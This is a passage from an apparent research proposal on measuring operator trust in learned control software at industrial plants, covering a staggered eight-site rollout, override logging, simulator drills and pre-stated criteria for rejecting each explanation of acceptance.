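Luo and colleagues switched between learned and conventional control on alternate days, which suits a comparison of energy use. Alternating days would not work for measuring trust, because an operator who saw the software fail on Monday will still remember on Tuesday. Comparing a site before and after installation is also weak, because a hot summer or news about chatbots could change opinions in the meantime. A better plan is to introduce the software at different sites at different times, in random order. The table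 shows how eight sites could do this in pairs.

| Sites | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 | Months 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Usual control | Watching only | Direct control | Direct control | Direct control | Direct control |
| C and D | Usual control | Usual control | Watching only | Direct control | Direct control | Direct control |
| E and F | Usual control | Usual control | Usual control | Watching only | Direct control | Direct control |
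| G and H | Usual control | Usual control | Usual control | Usual control | Watching only | Direct control |

In months 7 to 9, sites A and B have direct control while the other six sites do not. If trust changes at all eight, the software is probably not the cause.

Researchers would begin by interviewing operators about past incidents when they trusted or distrusted automation. They would also ask operators how well they thought they could run the plant by hand, what they thought of AI in general, and who would take the blame for a fault. Everyone would complete the 12-statement scale at the start and end of the study, and the three-statement version each month.

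During the watching-only period, the software would propose settings that nobody applied. Each operator would judge a sample of 50 proposals, including ten that engineers had deliberately made unsafe. Operators would know that some proposals were bad but not which ones. This would measure, without risk to the plant, how well they distinguish good advice from bad. However, operators who expect errors may look harder for them than they would on a normal shift.

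Once the software was in control within tight limits, operators could override it at any time. They would choose a reason from a short list that included a suspect sensor, maintenance, too little spare capacity and an instruction from a manager, and could add a comment. The log would also record the weather, the computing load and the number of recent alarms. Managers would see only totals, because operators who expected criticism would soon learn to choose the safest reason instead of the real one.

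Researchers would have to use simulator drills to study how operators respond to rare faults. Every three months, each shift team would face a failed pump, a stuck sensor, a lost network connection or a restart after a power cut. The software should handle the fault correctly in some drills, so that teams don't learn to always take over. Researchers would measure how quickly people noticed the fault, whether they were right to intervene and how well they ran the plant by hand. Drills measure skill better than trust because they cannot reproduce the fear of a real outage.

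Two further comparisons would help separate the possible causes of acceptance. At one site in each pair, chosen at random, managers would accept responsibility in writing for any fault that occurred while the software was in control. At every site, half the shift teams would see the software's reasons for its actions, while the others would see only the actions.

Some sites may abandon the software. One pilot in a study cited by Hobbs and colleagues thought a single mistake would make pilots switch a system off. Researchers should keep sites that abandon the software in the analysis, because leaving them out would make it seem more acceptable than it was.

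### Results that would count against each explanation

Researchers should write down beforehand which results would count against each explanation of why operators accept autonomous control. Otherwise they could make almost any pattern of overrides fit the theory they favour.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A good record builds trust | Unnecessary overrides fall fastest where the software performs best | They fall just as fast where it performs worst |
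| Understanding builds trust | Teams that see reasons override fewer good actions | These teams predict the software's actions better but override just as many good ones |
| People compare the software with themselves | Operators who rate their own skill above the software override it more | They override it no more than their colleagues do |
| Fear of blame prevents use | Operators switch the software off less often where managers accept responsibility | They switch it off equally often at both kinds of site |
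| Workload determines use | Reliance changes with the number of alarms | Reliance is the same on busy and quiet shifts |
| Teams teach their habits | Operators who change teams adopt the new team's override rate | They keep their old rate |
| General opinions of AI matter | Opinions at the start predict later overrides | They predict nothing after three months of use |

More than one explanation could be right. Finding no difference would count against an explanation only if the study was precise enough to detect one. Suppose operators switch the software off ten times a month at sites without the promise about blame, and the 95% interval for the effect of the promise runs from six fewer times to five more. That interval includes a halving, so the study would not have ruled out fear of blame. Researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would still matter, and reject an explanation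 only if the interval excludes a difference of that size. With four sites in each group, the test of blame will probably be inconclusive unless the effect is large. The test of understanding is more likely to give a clear result, because it compares teams that share a building, a plant and a manager.
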